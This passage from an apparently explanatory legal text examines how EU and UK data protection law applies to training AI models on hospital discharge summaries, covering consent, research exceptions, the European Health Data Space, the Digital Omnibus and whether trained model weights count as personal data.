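| (h) Health care | Public task or legitimate interests | Hospitals and clinicians bound by professional secrecy | Very doubtful |
| (i) Public health | Public task or legal obligation | Bodies covered by a specific law | Only if that law allows it |
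| (j) Scientific research | Public task or legitimate interests | Researchers covered by a specific law | Only as part of genuine research |

A fifth exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft adopted in April 2026, set a high threshold. The person must have deliberately made the information available to the general public, and publishing one fact about her health does not make the rest public. If the woman with the rare blood disorder wrote about her tooth extraction on an open website, the hospital still couldn't use this exception for her discharge summary.

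### Explicit consent

Explicit consent can cover a commercial product if the hospital tells patients plainly what it is for. According to the EDPB, being a patient does not in itself prevent someone from consenting freely. But a hospital should not rely on consent from people whose illness severely affects their capacity to give it. It also can't make treatment depend on consent to research that isn't necessary for the treatment, so it can't include consent to model training in the form that patients sign before surgery.

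Researchers often don't know in advance exactly what they will study. The EDPB therefore accepts broad consent to an area of research, such as oncology, but a form that mentions only "scientific research" is too vague. In one of its examples, a network of university hospitals asks patients to make their treatment data available for research in named medical disciplines. The hospitals collect new data under that consent for five years and then have to ask again. An ethics committee approves each project, and patients can follow the projects on a website or through a newsletter.

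Under dynamic consent, researchers ask patients to consent again for each new project or stage. They need to ask again when a project falls outside the area the patient agreed to, or outside what she could reasonably expect. Broad consent to haematology research would probably cover a study of whether a model can recognise blood disorders, but it would not cover a commercial tool that drafts summaries for every ward.

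Patients may also sign a form agreeing to take part in a study, as medical ethics often requires. That form doesn't necessarily meet the GDPR's standard for explicit consent to the use of their data, so the hospital has to check separately whether it does.

Consent is hard to obtain from a large number of patients. If the hospital can reach 70% of its 200,000 patients and half of those agree, it would have 70,000 summaries left. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't, for example in age or in how well they speak the language, so the model could work worse for the groups that rarely reply. But consent is the only route that leaves the decision to the woman with the blood disorder, and she can withdraw it later. Training done before she withdraws stays lawful, but the hospital must stop using her summary and delete or anonymise it, unless it has another basis for keeping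 it.

### Health care and public health

The health care exception, Article 9(2)(h), covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health care services. The processing must be based on EU law, national law or a contract with a health professional, and someone bound by professional secrecy must be responsible for the data. The exception clearly applies when a haematologist reads the woman's old summary before seeing her again.

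Training is harder to justify because the exception covers only processing that is necessary for the purposes it lists, and the hospital already wrote discharge summaries without a model. Using the patient's summary to adjust a model's weights also does nothing for her own treatment. The hospital could argue that a drafting tool for its own wards helps it manage its services, and that doctors have always learned from earlier patients. National law may give hospitals more room, for instance for quality improvement.

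The argument for relying on the health care exception becomes very weak once a company sells the model. The hospital can care for its patients even if the product is never sold to other hospitals, and the company's engineers are not treating anyone. The EDPB discusses several exceptions that researchers can use for sensitive data, and the health care exception is not among them.

Article 9(2)(i) covers processing for public health, including protecting against serious cross-border threats and ensuring high standards of quality and safety in care, medicines and medical devices. It applies only under a law that provides specific safeguards, in particular professional secrecy. A public health institute with a legal mandate could rely on it to train a model that spots outbreaks in hospital records, but a software company can't rely on it merely because a better drafting tool might improve care.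 Recital 54 adds that public health processing should not lead to employers, insurers or banks using the data for other purposes.

### What counts as scientific research

Research is the most promising route for many hospitals, and the term is broad under the GDPR. Recital 159 includes technological development and privately funded research. The EDPB accepts this but says the research must be genuinely scientific, and proposes six factors for deciding whether it is. If a project meets all six, the organisation can presume that it qualifies. If not, the organisation has to justify why the project is still research, which is easier the more factors it meets.

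The table applies the six factors to two possible projects with the hospital's summaries.

| Factor | A study with a university | The company's next product release |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | A research plan tests how often drafts omit a drug allergy | Engineers adjust the model until customers complain less |
| Ethical standards | An ethics committee reviews the plan | Only the company's lawyers review it |
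| Verifiability and transparency | The team publishes its methods and results | The company keeps both secret |
| Autonomy and independence | Qualified researchers choose the questions and can publish bad results | Sales staff set the targets |
| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | To find out when such drafts are safe | To win more customers |
| Potential to add to knowledge or apply it in a new way | Likely | Possible, but outsiders would learn nothing from it |

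A project with a profit motive can still count as research. In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up studies bias in generative AI with a university. An ethics board reviews the work, the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper, and the start-up may still use the results commercially. In another example, a retailer's marketing staff analyse customers' purchases to plan advertising and do not share the results, so the project is not research.

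Most medical AI products probably fall between these examples. A company could fund a proper study with the hospital, publish it and sell the resulting model. The first model could reasonably be considered a result of research. If the company then asks for another 50,000 summaries each year just to keep the product competitive, it is much closer to the retailer.

The six factors may suit some fields better than others, since methods and publication habits vary and a data protection authority has no special expertise in them. But if companies could decide for themselves what counts as research, the exception would cover almost any product.

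Even genuine research cannot rely on the GDPR alone, because Article 9(2)(j) applies only through an EU or national law that is proportionate and includes specific safeguards. The EDPB lists examples from Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and several other countries, but has not reviewed them. A hospital has to show that its country's law covers the project and that it has adopted the required safeguards. If no law covers the project, the EDPB's main alternative is explicit consent.

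Article 89 requires further safeguards for research. Researchers should use anonymised data if it is good enough for the purpose, and pseudonymised data if it isn't. They may use data that directly identifies people only when strictly necessary. A model that drafts discharge summaries doesn't need patients' names or telephone numbers, so the hospital should remove them before training.

### Using old records for a new purpose

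The hospital's clinicians wrote the summaries for patient care. The GDPR normally allows an organisation to reuse data only for a purpose compatible with the original one. Under Article 6(4), the hospital has to consider the link between the two purposes, the relationship in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for patients and the safeguards. Most of these factors weigh against reusing the summaries for a commercial product, because patients confide in their doctors to get treatment and health data are among the most sensitive kinds of data.

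Article 5 presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, so a hospital that reuses summaries for research can skip the compatibility test. The EDPB extends the presumption to a hospital that passes summaries to a research institute for the institute's own studies. But an organisation that collected data for research has to run the test before using them for something else.

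Compatibility doesn't make the reuse lawful by itself. According to the EDPB, a hospital can often keep the same legal basis if it first used the data for a public task or a legitimate interest, but usually not if it relied on consent or a legal obligation. It also has to check the Article 9 exception again. The hospital created the summaries under the health care exception, which doesn't fit a research project well, so it will normally have to switch to the consent or research exception.

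If the hospital or its partner relies on legitimate interests, genuine research carries significant weight in the balance against patients' interests. The EDPB suggests consulting patient organisations about what patients expect. Measures that the GDPR requires anyway, such as an impact assessment, don't count as extra protection in this balance, so the hospital has to offer something beyond them.

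The GDPR also allows longer storage for research. A hospital may keep the training set so that others can check its results, or for later projects in a specified area of research. It can't keep 200,000 summaries indefinitely in case they become useful.

#### Telling the patients

Under Article 13(3), an organisation that collected data from people must tell them about a new purpose before using the data for it. A research institute that receives the summaries from the hospital comes under Article 14 instead. It need not contact patients if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided that it protects their interests in other ways, such as publishing the information. Article 13 has no such exception, so the hospital may have to contact its former patients individually even where the institute could put a notice on its website.

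The EDPB recommends letting patients leave contact details and setting up a web page or app where they can follow how researchers use their data. These measures would help the woman with the blood disorder, who needs to know about a project before she can object to it.

#### The impact assessment

Large-scale processing of health data requires a data protection impact assessment under Article 35. The hospital has to describe the project, explain why it needs the data, assess the risks to patients and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before processing the data.

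One risk is that the model memorises patient records. An assessment that reported only an average leakage rate would be inadequate, because Knolle and colleagues found a few highly exposed patients in datasets where the average looked safe. The hospital could identify unusual summaries before training and decide whether it needs them. But it can't leave out everyone with a rare disease if it wants the model to work for such patients.

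### The European Health Data Space

At present, a company that wants records from hospitals in five EU countries has to deal with five sets of research laws. The European Health Data Space Regulation (Regulation 2025/327), in force since 26 March 2025, creates a common procedure for getting access. Its main rules on secondary use, meaning use for purposes other than the patient's own care, apply from 26 March 2029. For some kinds of data, including genomic data, they apply from 26 March 2031.

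Article 53 of the Regulation lists the permitted purposes, including public health, official statistics, teaching and scientific research in health. The research must aim to benefit patients, health professionals or others who use its results, and must serve public health, health technology assessment or the quality and safety of care, medicines or devices. Such research expressly includes developing products and services, and training, testing and evaluating algorithms. Article 54 forbids certain uses, such as advertising or making decisions that harm people, including refusing them a job or insurance.

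This gives companies a clearer opening than the general research exception. The software company would get its data in four steps:

1. It applies for a data permit from a health data access body, a public body that each member state must designate. The application explains what the company wants to do, which data it needs and how it will protect them. If anonymised data are not enough, it has to justify using pseudonymised data and name its legal basis.
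2. The access body normally decides within three months, and can take three more for a complex application.
3. The hospital must supply the summaries, whether or not it likes the project.
4. The company trains the model in a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal data.

The company may not try to re-identify patients, and it must publish its results within 18 months of finishing. A permit lasts at most ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more. The fourth step could be a problem, because the company can take its model away only if the weights are not personal data.

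The EDPB confirms that organisations doing scientific research on the basis of legitimate interests can rely on Article 53(1)(e) of the European Health Data Space Regulation for their exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. That Regulation doesn't repeat the board's six factors. It is unclear whether an access body would reject a company whose project is useful product development but fails several of the factors.

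Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse the decision. Member states may override an opt-out for certain important public purposes, but only for public bodies or those working for them, and under strict conditions. If the woman with the blood disorder opts out in May, a permit issued in June can't include her summary, but a company that got its permit in April can keep using it. Her data is included by default, so the right protects her only if she knows about it.

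### The dispute over Foresight

In England, Foresight looked like a straightforward research project, but a dispute arose over whether it had permission to use patient records. Foresight is a generative model that, like Comet, learns to predict a patient's next medical event from earlier ones. *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, from the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, describes a pilot run by researchers at University College London and King's College London, who hope the model will show where early treatment could improve or save lives.

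The researchers trained Foresight on de-identified records of about 57 million people, inside the secure data environment of NHS England, which runs England's health service. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*, NHS England had made a data sharing agreement with a consortium that the British Heart Foundation brought together.

General practitioners (GPs) had supplied some of the records for research on Covid-19. Pulse Today's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners did not know that NHS England was using these data to train a model. Their joint IT committee wrote to question whether the project was lawful, and said it was "very surprised and extremely concerned".

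On 4 June 2025, the RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, publicly pointed out that GPs are controllers of their patients' data and said she wanted to be sure that nobody was using it beyond its scope (RCGP, 2025). The committee had asked NHS England to pause the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project, and its undated web page *Foresight AI case study* still lists it as "currently paused".

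That page presents Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", which connects it to the purpose the GPs supplied their data for. The research centre describes it much more broadly. A model that predicts all kinds of illness might help with the after-effects of a pandemic, but the GPs could reasonably say that this was not what they had agreed to.

De-identification doesn't settle the dispute either. The model learns from the order of events in each patient's life, so the dataset has to keep those events together. Such histories can be distinctive, as the Italian authority found in the IQVIA case. If NHS England can still link the records to patients, they remain personal data for NHS England under the UK GDPR, and it needs a legal basis and an exception to train on them.

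Foresight would probably satisfy most of the EDPB's six factors, though they don't bind the UK. The doctors' objection was about the terms of access to the records. A presumption that research is compatible with the original purpose doesn't widen a law or agreement that allowed access only for Covid-19 research.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 proposed two GDPR rules for AI. Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. An exception in Article 9(2)(k) would let them process some sensitive data that end up in their datasets.

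In April 2026, the member states' draft in the Council of the EU explicitly rejected the first rule, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The position they agreed on 21 October restored the rule as Article 88bis. That position also leaves the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

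Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that Article 88bis would put an existing but disputed practice into law. Developers would not need consent under Article 6, but they would still need safeguards and would have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. People could object under Article 21 whatever the legal basis.

#### Little change for the hospital

The new exception for sensitive data is narrow. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU's presidency suggested limiting it to "incidental and residual processing". According to the recitals of a 21 May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the exception is for a developer that doesn't need sensitive data, did not plan to use them and has taken steps to avoid them, but still finds some in its dataset or model. A developer that needs sensitive data for its purpose must rely on the existing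 exceptions or another EU law.

The hospital chose its 200,000 discharge summaries because they consist of health data. Legitimate interests might give a private hospital or the software company a firmer basis under Article 6, but neither could use the new exception for data chosen this way. The October position keeps this limit. According to Cornelißen, health data may be present only incidentally, and developers may not collect them on purpose.

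Developers of general models would benefit more. At present, one sensitive item in a dataset can bring the whole set under Article 9, as the CJEU held in the Meta case. Under the October position, a company that finds such data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Council of the EU's May draft also accepts this alternative when deletion would take manifestly disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model. That draft excludes sensitive data that users type into a finished system.

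A separate provision on pseudonymisation, Article 25a, could matter more for patient records. It largely follows the *SRB* judgment. As Cornelißen describes it, coded data would not be personal data for a recipient that can't identify the people behind them. If the software company received coded summaries as an independent buyer and couldn't identify anyone, it would need neither an Article 6 basis nor an Article 9 exception for its own training. The hospital would still need both to hand over the summaries.

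#### Arguments for and against

Supporters want lower costs and more legal certainty. White quotes Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister speaking for the presidency of the Council of the EU, as saying the package will "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". On sensitive data, the Council argues in its May draft that the law should not disproportionately hinder AI development. This is a serious point, because a company that trains on billions of pages can't ask everyone mentioned in them for consent, and no filter will find every reference to an illness.

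noyb's *AI* (2026) attacks the October position as "digital expropriation". noyb, the privacy organisation founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues that the profits of AI companies would generally override people's fundamental rights. In its view, the text would cover data that people entered decades ago and people who have never used an AI company's services. It also points out that the right to object and the duty to adopt technical safeguards already exist, so repeating them adds nothing. It expects large American companies to benefit most because they hold the most data.

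noyb goes too far in claiming that companies could use personal data with almost no restrictions. Legitimate interests still require a balance, and patient records still need an Article 9 exception. The campaign network European Digital Rights makes a more cautious version of the argument in EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. It fears that a special rule for AI would create a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. Regulators and courts might then give less weight to people's interests, even though the wording of the test stays the same.

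Some public bodies also object. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides, reports that in a joint opinion from February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for a rule on legitimate interests and asked for a clearer scope for the sensitive-data exception. Latvia told the Council of the EU that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. The exception would not cover a hospital that searches its records with ordinary statistical software.

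Not every government supported the position in October. noyb wrote that Germany did, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Parliament plans to settle its own position in February 2027, and then it and the governments have to negotiate a common text.

The weakest part of the sensitive-data exception may be the duty to delete what the developer finds. Suppose a company scrapes an open patient forum along with millions of other pages, and the woman with the blood disorder has posted there. The company would have to remove her posts if it found them, but with a poor filter it might never notice them and would have less to delete. The requirement to take effective measures should prevent this, but only if regulators check how hard the company looked.

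## Whether a trained model is personal data under the GDPR

Once the hospital has trained its text model, it has to work out whether the GDPR also applies to the weights. If the weights are personal data, the hospital, the software company and every buyer need a legal basis to store and use them, and perhaps an Article 9 exception.

Most European regulators that have addressed whether a trained model is personal data say it depends on the model. A formula with five coefficients is nearly always anonymous, but a text model that reproduces patients' notes is not. The data protection authority in Hamburg, Germany, disagrees and holds that language models do not store personal data.

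### The argument that weights can be personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. For weights to meet that definition, three things must be true of at least one patient:

1. The weights carry information from her record.
2. That information relates to her.
3. Someone could identify her by means reasonably likely to be used.

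Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards made an early version of this argument in *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), relying on model inversion and membership inference. Suppose an insurer knows its customers' ages, postcodes and medicines, and obtains a model trained on hospital records. It could use an inversion attack to estimate what the hospital's records contain about customers who were also patients there. If the estimates are more accurate for those customers than for others, the attack has revealed something about them in particular.

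Veale and colleagues compared such a model to pseudonymised data, because someone with additional information can identify individuals from either. They claimed only that the law could classify some models as personal data, and they were equally interested in whether the resulting rights would help people.

The evidence for their first step was fairly weak in 2018. The warfarin study, one of the best-known inversion attacks, mostly revealed a general pattern. Li and colleagues provided much stronger evidence in 2025, when they measured the recitation of hospital notes.

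### Do weights carry information from a record?

In a 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg authority denied that a large language model is personal data. Before training, software may split a surname into three or four tokens, none of which refers to anybody. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reflect how tokens relate to each other across a huge number of texts. The authority argued that neither a token nor a single weight leads to a particular person, unlike the IP address in *Breyer*, which the CJEU treated as personal data for that reason. When a model produces true details about a real person, the authority argued, it generates them anew, and the match may be a coincidence.

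On this view, storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR. People can demand access, correction or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Training on personal data must still comply with the law.

Although the fragments in a model mean nothing on their own, the model may still contain personal data. A compressed file also consists of meaningless pieces, but compressing a medical record doesn't make it anonymous. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the link, and personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as long as someone can extract the data.

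Whether the weights carry something from one record is a question the hospital can measure, at least in principle. Suppose it runs the EDPB's comparison on the model itself, training it once with the summary of the woman with the rare blood disorder and once without. It then gives both models the opening of her summary and looks at the next 30 tokens. The model that never saw her summary gives each correct token a probability of 0.3, and the other gives it 0.98. The chances of reproducing the whole passage are

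without her summary: 0.3³⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶

with her summary: 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them measures, in bits, what the weights have retained about the passage:

log₂ (0.55 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁶)) ≈ 51 bits

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so it's as if the weights held the answers to 51 such questions about her. Nobody could identify which weights hold them, but the answers can only have come from her summary, because nothing else differed between the two models.

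The same comparison addresses the objection about coincidence. If both models had given the passage a probability of 0.55, the result would be zero bits, and the passage would be a stock phrase. Li and colleagues ran a rougher version of this test by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, and found that stock phrases explained only a minority of the matches.

Hamburg's view fits some other models better. Stibbe and colleagues found hardly any trace of individual patients in their model of coded events. The first step of the argument is therefore true of some models and some patients, but a regulator can't assume it is true of all of them.

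### Does that information relate to the patient?

A passage from the woman's discharge summary clearly relates to her because of its content. General medical knowledge is harder to classify, because a model can also use it to draw conclusions about her.

Under the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines, a conclusion about a person can make a dataset personal data only if it depends on that person's own record. In one example, a bank finds a pattern in old loans and uses it to predict that a new applicant will not repay. The applicant was never in the dataset, so the prediction doesn't make the dataset personal data.

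In the draft, the EDPB then applies this to AI models, which it describes as data aggregated to represent correlations in the original information. Models rarely contain separate records that someone could isolate or link, so the No Inference criterion matters most. According to the EDPB, a model fails this criterion if someone can prompt it with additional information and get new facts about a particular person, provided that those facts could affect her rights or interests and depend on her data.

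This is narrower than the test in the 2024 opinion, where the EDPB told authorities to check that no output relates to the people whose data trained the model. Almost every medical model would fail that test if it were read literally. Suppose a doctor enters the woman's chart next year and a risk score predicts a long stay. That output relates to her, and she was in the training data. But the score would have been practically the same if the model had not been trained on her summary. The 2026 draft treats the prediction as personal data but does not treat the model as personal data on that basis, which is more sensible.

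Inaccurate information can still be personal data. The EDPB notes that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically. If the hospital's model merges the woman's history with another patient's and attributes an overdose to her, the output is still about her, and probably does her more harm than a correct one would.

To compare the model with and without each patient's record, the hospital would have to retrain it 200,000 times, which isn't feasible for a large model. Knolle and colleagues' method needs far fewer runs, but most hospitals couldn't train a model with billions of weights even 200 times. The EDPB offers two alternatives. A holder can trace how the model reached the conclusion, which is difficult for a large neural network, or show that the same conclusion could have come from general knowledge or from information about the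 wider population. For example, if the model recommends warfarin for a condition and a textbook does too, the hospital doesn't have to explain how the model reached that recommendation.

The approach also leaves some harm outside the definition of personal data. If an insurer guessed the woman's genes from a general pattern, as in the warfarin study, the guess would be personal data held by the insurer, but she could not object that the model contained data about her.

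### Could anyone identify her?

The Hamburg authority also argued that attacks on language models can take disproportionate effort or break the law, and therefore don't count as means reasonably likely to be used. This is true of many attacks that need thousands of queries and a trained specialist, but not of a tool that prints another patient's name when a doctor types an ordinary phrase.

In the 2026 draft, the EDPB observes that most documented re-identification techniques now need limited resources and run on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time. Obtaining the additional information may be harder, but a former husband with an old copy of the woman's discharge letter already has it.

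The husband may learn something new about her from the model, such as the antidepressant prescribed after the date of his copy, even though he has already identified her and the model does not help him to identify anyone. The EDPB has this kind of case in mind when it discusses prompting a model with what one already knows.

#### How sure the attacker has to be

The EDPB counts an attack only if it gives the attacker enough confidence to distinguish a person and treat her differently. In its example, someone estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation. The estimate is reliable for only one employee, and the person making it can't tell which one, so it doesn't violate the No Inference criterion.

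The example suggests that, when membership inference is possible, the same weights could be personal data for an employer who has seen a job applicant's prescription and anonymous for one who hasn't. In the earlier HIV example, a flagged applicant had only a 9.1% chance of being in the training data, so the clinic could argue that the employer can't be confident about anyone. If the employer had already seen a prescription, the chance was 92%, and the argument fails.

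The EDPB gives no figure for sufficient confidence, and 9.1% may already be too much. An employer who rejects everyone the test flags is treating those people differently, even if the test is wrong about them. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU required only some probability that a customer was the one who needed the medicine. That case was about whether data concern health, so the Court did not have to decide how much certainty identification requires, but a patient's lawyer would cite it.

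#### Bans on extraction

A company that publishes model weights can use a licence to forbid users from extracting training data, but the EDPB considers such contractual bans less significant than statutory ones. Even a statutory ban would offer less protection if the weights are available worldwide, because European law doesn't effectively bind everyone who could download them.

### The EDPB's test for a finished model

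In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. It noted that national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's opinion, adopted on 17 December, said that such models are not always anonymous, so authorities have to assess each one.

Some models are personal data by design. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate that person, and a model built to answer questions about particular people with information from its training data. A hospital assistant that used its weights to answer staff questions about named former patients would also be personal data by design.

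The hospital's drafting tool is not meant to reveal anything about former patients. For a model like this, two likelihoods must be insignificant:

- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about the training patients directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, whether they intend to or not.

Authorities have to consider everyone who might get the model, including people who were never supposed to have it. A filter that blocks names in the model's answers may make it less likely that someone obtains personal data by querying the model. It does not make extracting the data from the model itself less likely, because a person with the weights can run them without the filter.

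Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average isn't enough. Suppose that each of the 200,000 patients faces a one-in-a-million chance of exposure. The chance that the model exposes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The test measures each patient's risk separately, so this model could still pass. A model that reliably reproduces only the summary of the woman with the blood disorder would fail. Since nobody can remove her passage from the file, the whole file would then be personal data.

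The hospital has to supply the evidence that its model is anonymous. By default, the EDPB expects models to need a thorough evaluation before anyone can call them anonymous. If the authority isn't convinced by the documentation, it can find that the hospital has failed to meet its duty of accountability, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

Somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and an outsider can't compare a model's outputs with summaries that only the hospital holds. One can still object that this requires the hospital to prove a negative. No set of tests covers every attack, and "insignificant" has no numerical value, so a cautious hospital may never feel able to claim anonymity. The vague threshold is the more serious fault, because two authorities could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, which the Irish request was meant to prevent.

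### France and the United Kingdom

In 2025 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published recommendations for applying the case-by-case approach. A developer that trains a model on personal data has to analyse whether the model is anonymous and document the result. The analysis should include attempts to extract data from the model unless the risk is plainly negligible. Signs that a model needs testing include many parameters relative to the amount of training data, rare or unusual records in that data, and the ability to generate text or images.

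The CNIL also assesses the model separately from the system built on it. If the model isn't anonymous, the system may fall outside the GDPR with respect to the training data if it reliably prevents users from extracting those data. If the software company keeps the weights on its own server and gives other hospitals only a well-tested drafting screen, the company could hold personal data from the training records while those hospitals do not. A hospital that installs the weights on its own computers would have a weaker case that it holds none of those data.

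The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) hasn't accepted the Hamburg view either. In its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), the ICO described as a misconception the idea that generative models have no data protection implications of their own. It said that a model may embed its training data in a form that allows others to retrieve them, and that this risk needed more research.

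On 8 October 2026 the ICO published expectations for developers of generative models. Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that they cover transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, special-category data, and the relationship between models and personal data. The regulator also announced that day that ten developers had changed their data practices, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). These developers make general models and include Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Some of the ten have only promised changes so far.

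Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts it is still unresolved how people can have their details removed from a model that has already learned from them. This would hardly be a problem if models never contained anyone's details. However, the ICO would not necessarily treat every model as personal data, so a hospital in England still has to examine its own.

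### Personal for the hospital, anonymous for its customer?

In *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU accepted that the same coded comments could be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The same could in principle be true of a model's weights. The hospital still has the 200,000 summaries, so it can enter the opening of any of them, see what the model adds and know whose history it is reading. A hospital abroad that has never treated the patients may see only a plausible history that it cannot link to anyone.

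The comparison with *SRB* is difficult because a text model has no separate key that the hospital could keep to itself. If the model has memorised a name, it can output that name to any customer.

Customers may also know the same patients. Hospitals refer people with rare disorders to specialist centres, and those centres are likely buyers of a model trained on such cases. A haematologist there could recognise the woman. The weights would then be personal data for that centre, even if they were anonymous for a small orthopaedic clinic that bought the same model.

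Under the EDPB's rule on onward transfers, the file would also be personal data for the clinic if the clinic were likely to resell it to such a centre.

Where the split does hold, the same model file is personal data for the hospital but not for the orthopaedic clinic. The hospital would need a legal basis to hand it over and would have to tell patients who receives it. The clinic would owe nothing for the weights to the patients whose records were used in training, so a patient could enforce her rights against the hospital but not against the clinic.

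The EDPB warns that re-identification usually becomes easier over time, and that anonymous data become personal again once the risk of re-identification is no longer insignificant. A new extraction method could therefore make the clinic a controller, even if the file on its computers has not changed.

Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, opposes narrowing the definition of personal data. In October 2026 he wrote a paper on the use of personal and "supposedly anonymised" data to train AI. According to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), he welcomes the withdrawal of the European Commission's proposal to amend the definition, but warns that attempts to revive it continue. He believes the amendment would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU and violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

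Korff also criticises the EU's AI Act, a separate law on the safety of AI products. He sees no justification for its exemptions for research and for commercial testing before a product reaches the market. He argues that its article on training data weakens the limits on reusing data and on processing sensitive data where those limits are needed most. If weights were anonymous for everyone without the original records, most buyers of hospital models would have no GDPR duties towards the patients whose records were used in training, and the AI Act would not fill that gap.

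If the definition of personal data ignored the holder's means of identifying people, the orthopaedic clinic would have to answer patients' requests even though it couldn't identify the patients or find their data. The current approach avoids this but depends on buyers honestly assessing their own means.

### Are the weights health data too?

If weights contain personal data about patients, Article 9 may apply to keeping, selling and running them. The EDPB did not decide this in its 2024 opinion, which excluded special-category data from its analysis and only restated the Meta judgment's rules on mixed data and on data that people have made public. The UK consultation of 2024 did not specifically consider special-category data either, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*.

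#### The case for applying Article 9

The case law suggests fairly clearly that a model trained on patient records is personal data. Storage and disclosure are both processing, so a company that keeps and sells the model file processes any personal data it contains. Anything the model may have memorised about the training patients came from medical records. Under *Lindenapotheke*, it doesn't matter that the company doesn't want to know anyone's diagnosis.

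The Meta rule on inseparable data makes this stricter. Weights are an extreme example of such data, because one memorised diagnosis is spread over millions of numbers that also store grammar and general medicine. Someone who buys a file of weights obtains everything in it at once, just as Meta did with the data it collected, although a company could argue that buying a file differs from collecting data.

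#### The case for a lighter rule

The main argument on the other side relies on a case about search engines. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), several people wanted Google to remove links to pages that revealed sensitive facts about them. The CJEU held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine too, but only within the limits of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, the operator has to check a link only when the person concerned asks. Otherwise search engines would be illegal, because they can't get consent from everyone mentioned on the internet.

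The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for private organisations that train on data from the internet, borrows from that judgment. As Jameson summarises it, incidental and leftover sensitive data may fall outside the strict ban if four conditions are met:

- the processing resembles what a search engine does;
- the developer did not collect the sensitive data on purpose;
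- it was genuinely difficult to know beforehand whether the collection would include them;
- the developer takes measures to prevent their spread.

The hospital can't meet the second or third condition, because it chose the summaries for their medical content. The software company knew this too. A hospital that buys the finished model has a better argument, since it wants a drafting tool and has no interest in other people's diagnoses. But that hospital also knew the model had learned from discharge summaries, and a tool that drafts notes isn't much like a search engine.

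A third possibility is that Article 9 applies only when an output reveals something about a patient's health. This would fit the Hamburg authority's view that the law should apply to inputs and outputs. Companies could hold and trade the weights freely, but the woman with the blood disorder would be protected only after the model had leaked her history. This reading is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR's definition of processing, which expressly includes storage.

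#### What each answer would mean

| Activity | Weights are anonymous | Personal data, with the lighter search-engine rule | Personal data, with Article 9 in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital keeps the weights | No GDPR duties for the file | Not available, because it chose health data on purpose | Needs an exception, most likely research under a national law |
| The company sells them | Free to sell | Probably not available for the same reason | Needs patients' explicit consent, or a sale that forms part of genuine research |
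| Another hospital runs the model | Duties only towards its own patients | Must prevent leaks and act on patients' requests | Could try the health care exception |
| A stranger downloads the weights | No GDPR duties for the file | Doubtful, since a stranger may take no measures at all | Almost never has an exception, except for purely household use |

The health care exception fits the buying hospital better than it fits the company, because the hospital's doctors treat patients. But the exception covers only necessary processing, and one patient's memorised history doesn't help doctors treat another. The hospital would have to argue that it needs the model as a whole and can't obtain one that hasn't memorised patients' histories.

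The better reading of current law is that Article 9 applies in full. The member states' drafts on the Digital Omnibus support this reading, because they provide an exception for developers that find sensitive data in a model, which would be pointless if a model could never contain any. This reading is harsh for companies, because a commercial model trained on patient records without explicit consent is in most cases either anonymous or unlawful to sell. A court that found this too severe might lower the standard for anonymity, which would leave patients worse off than a moderate rule would.

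### Four models compared

The table applies the main positions to four models the hospital might build. The Hamburg paper covers only language models, so it doesn't classify the first two models.

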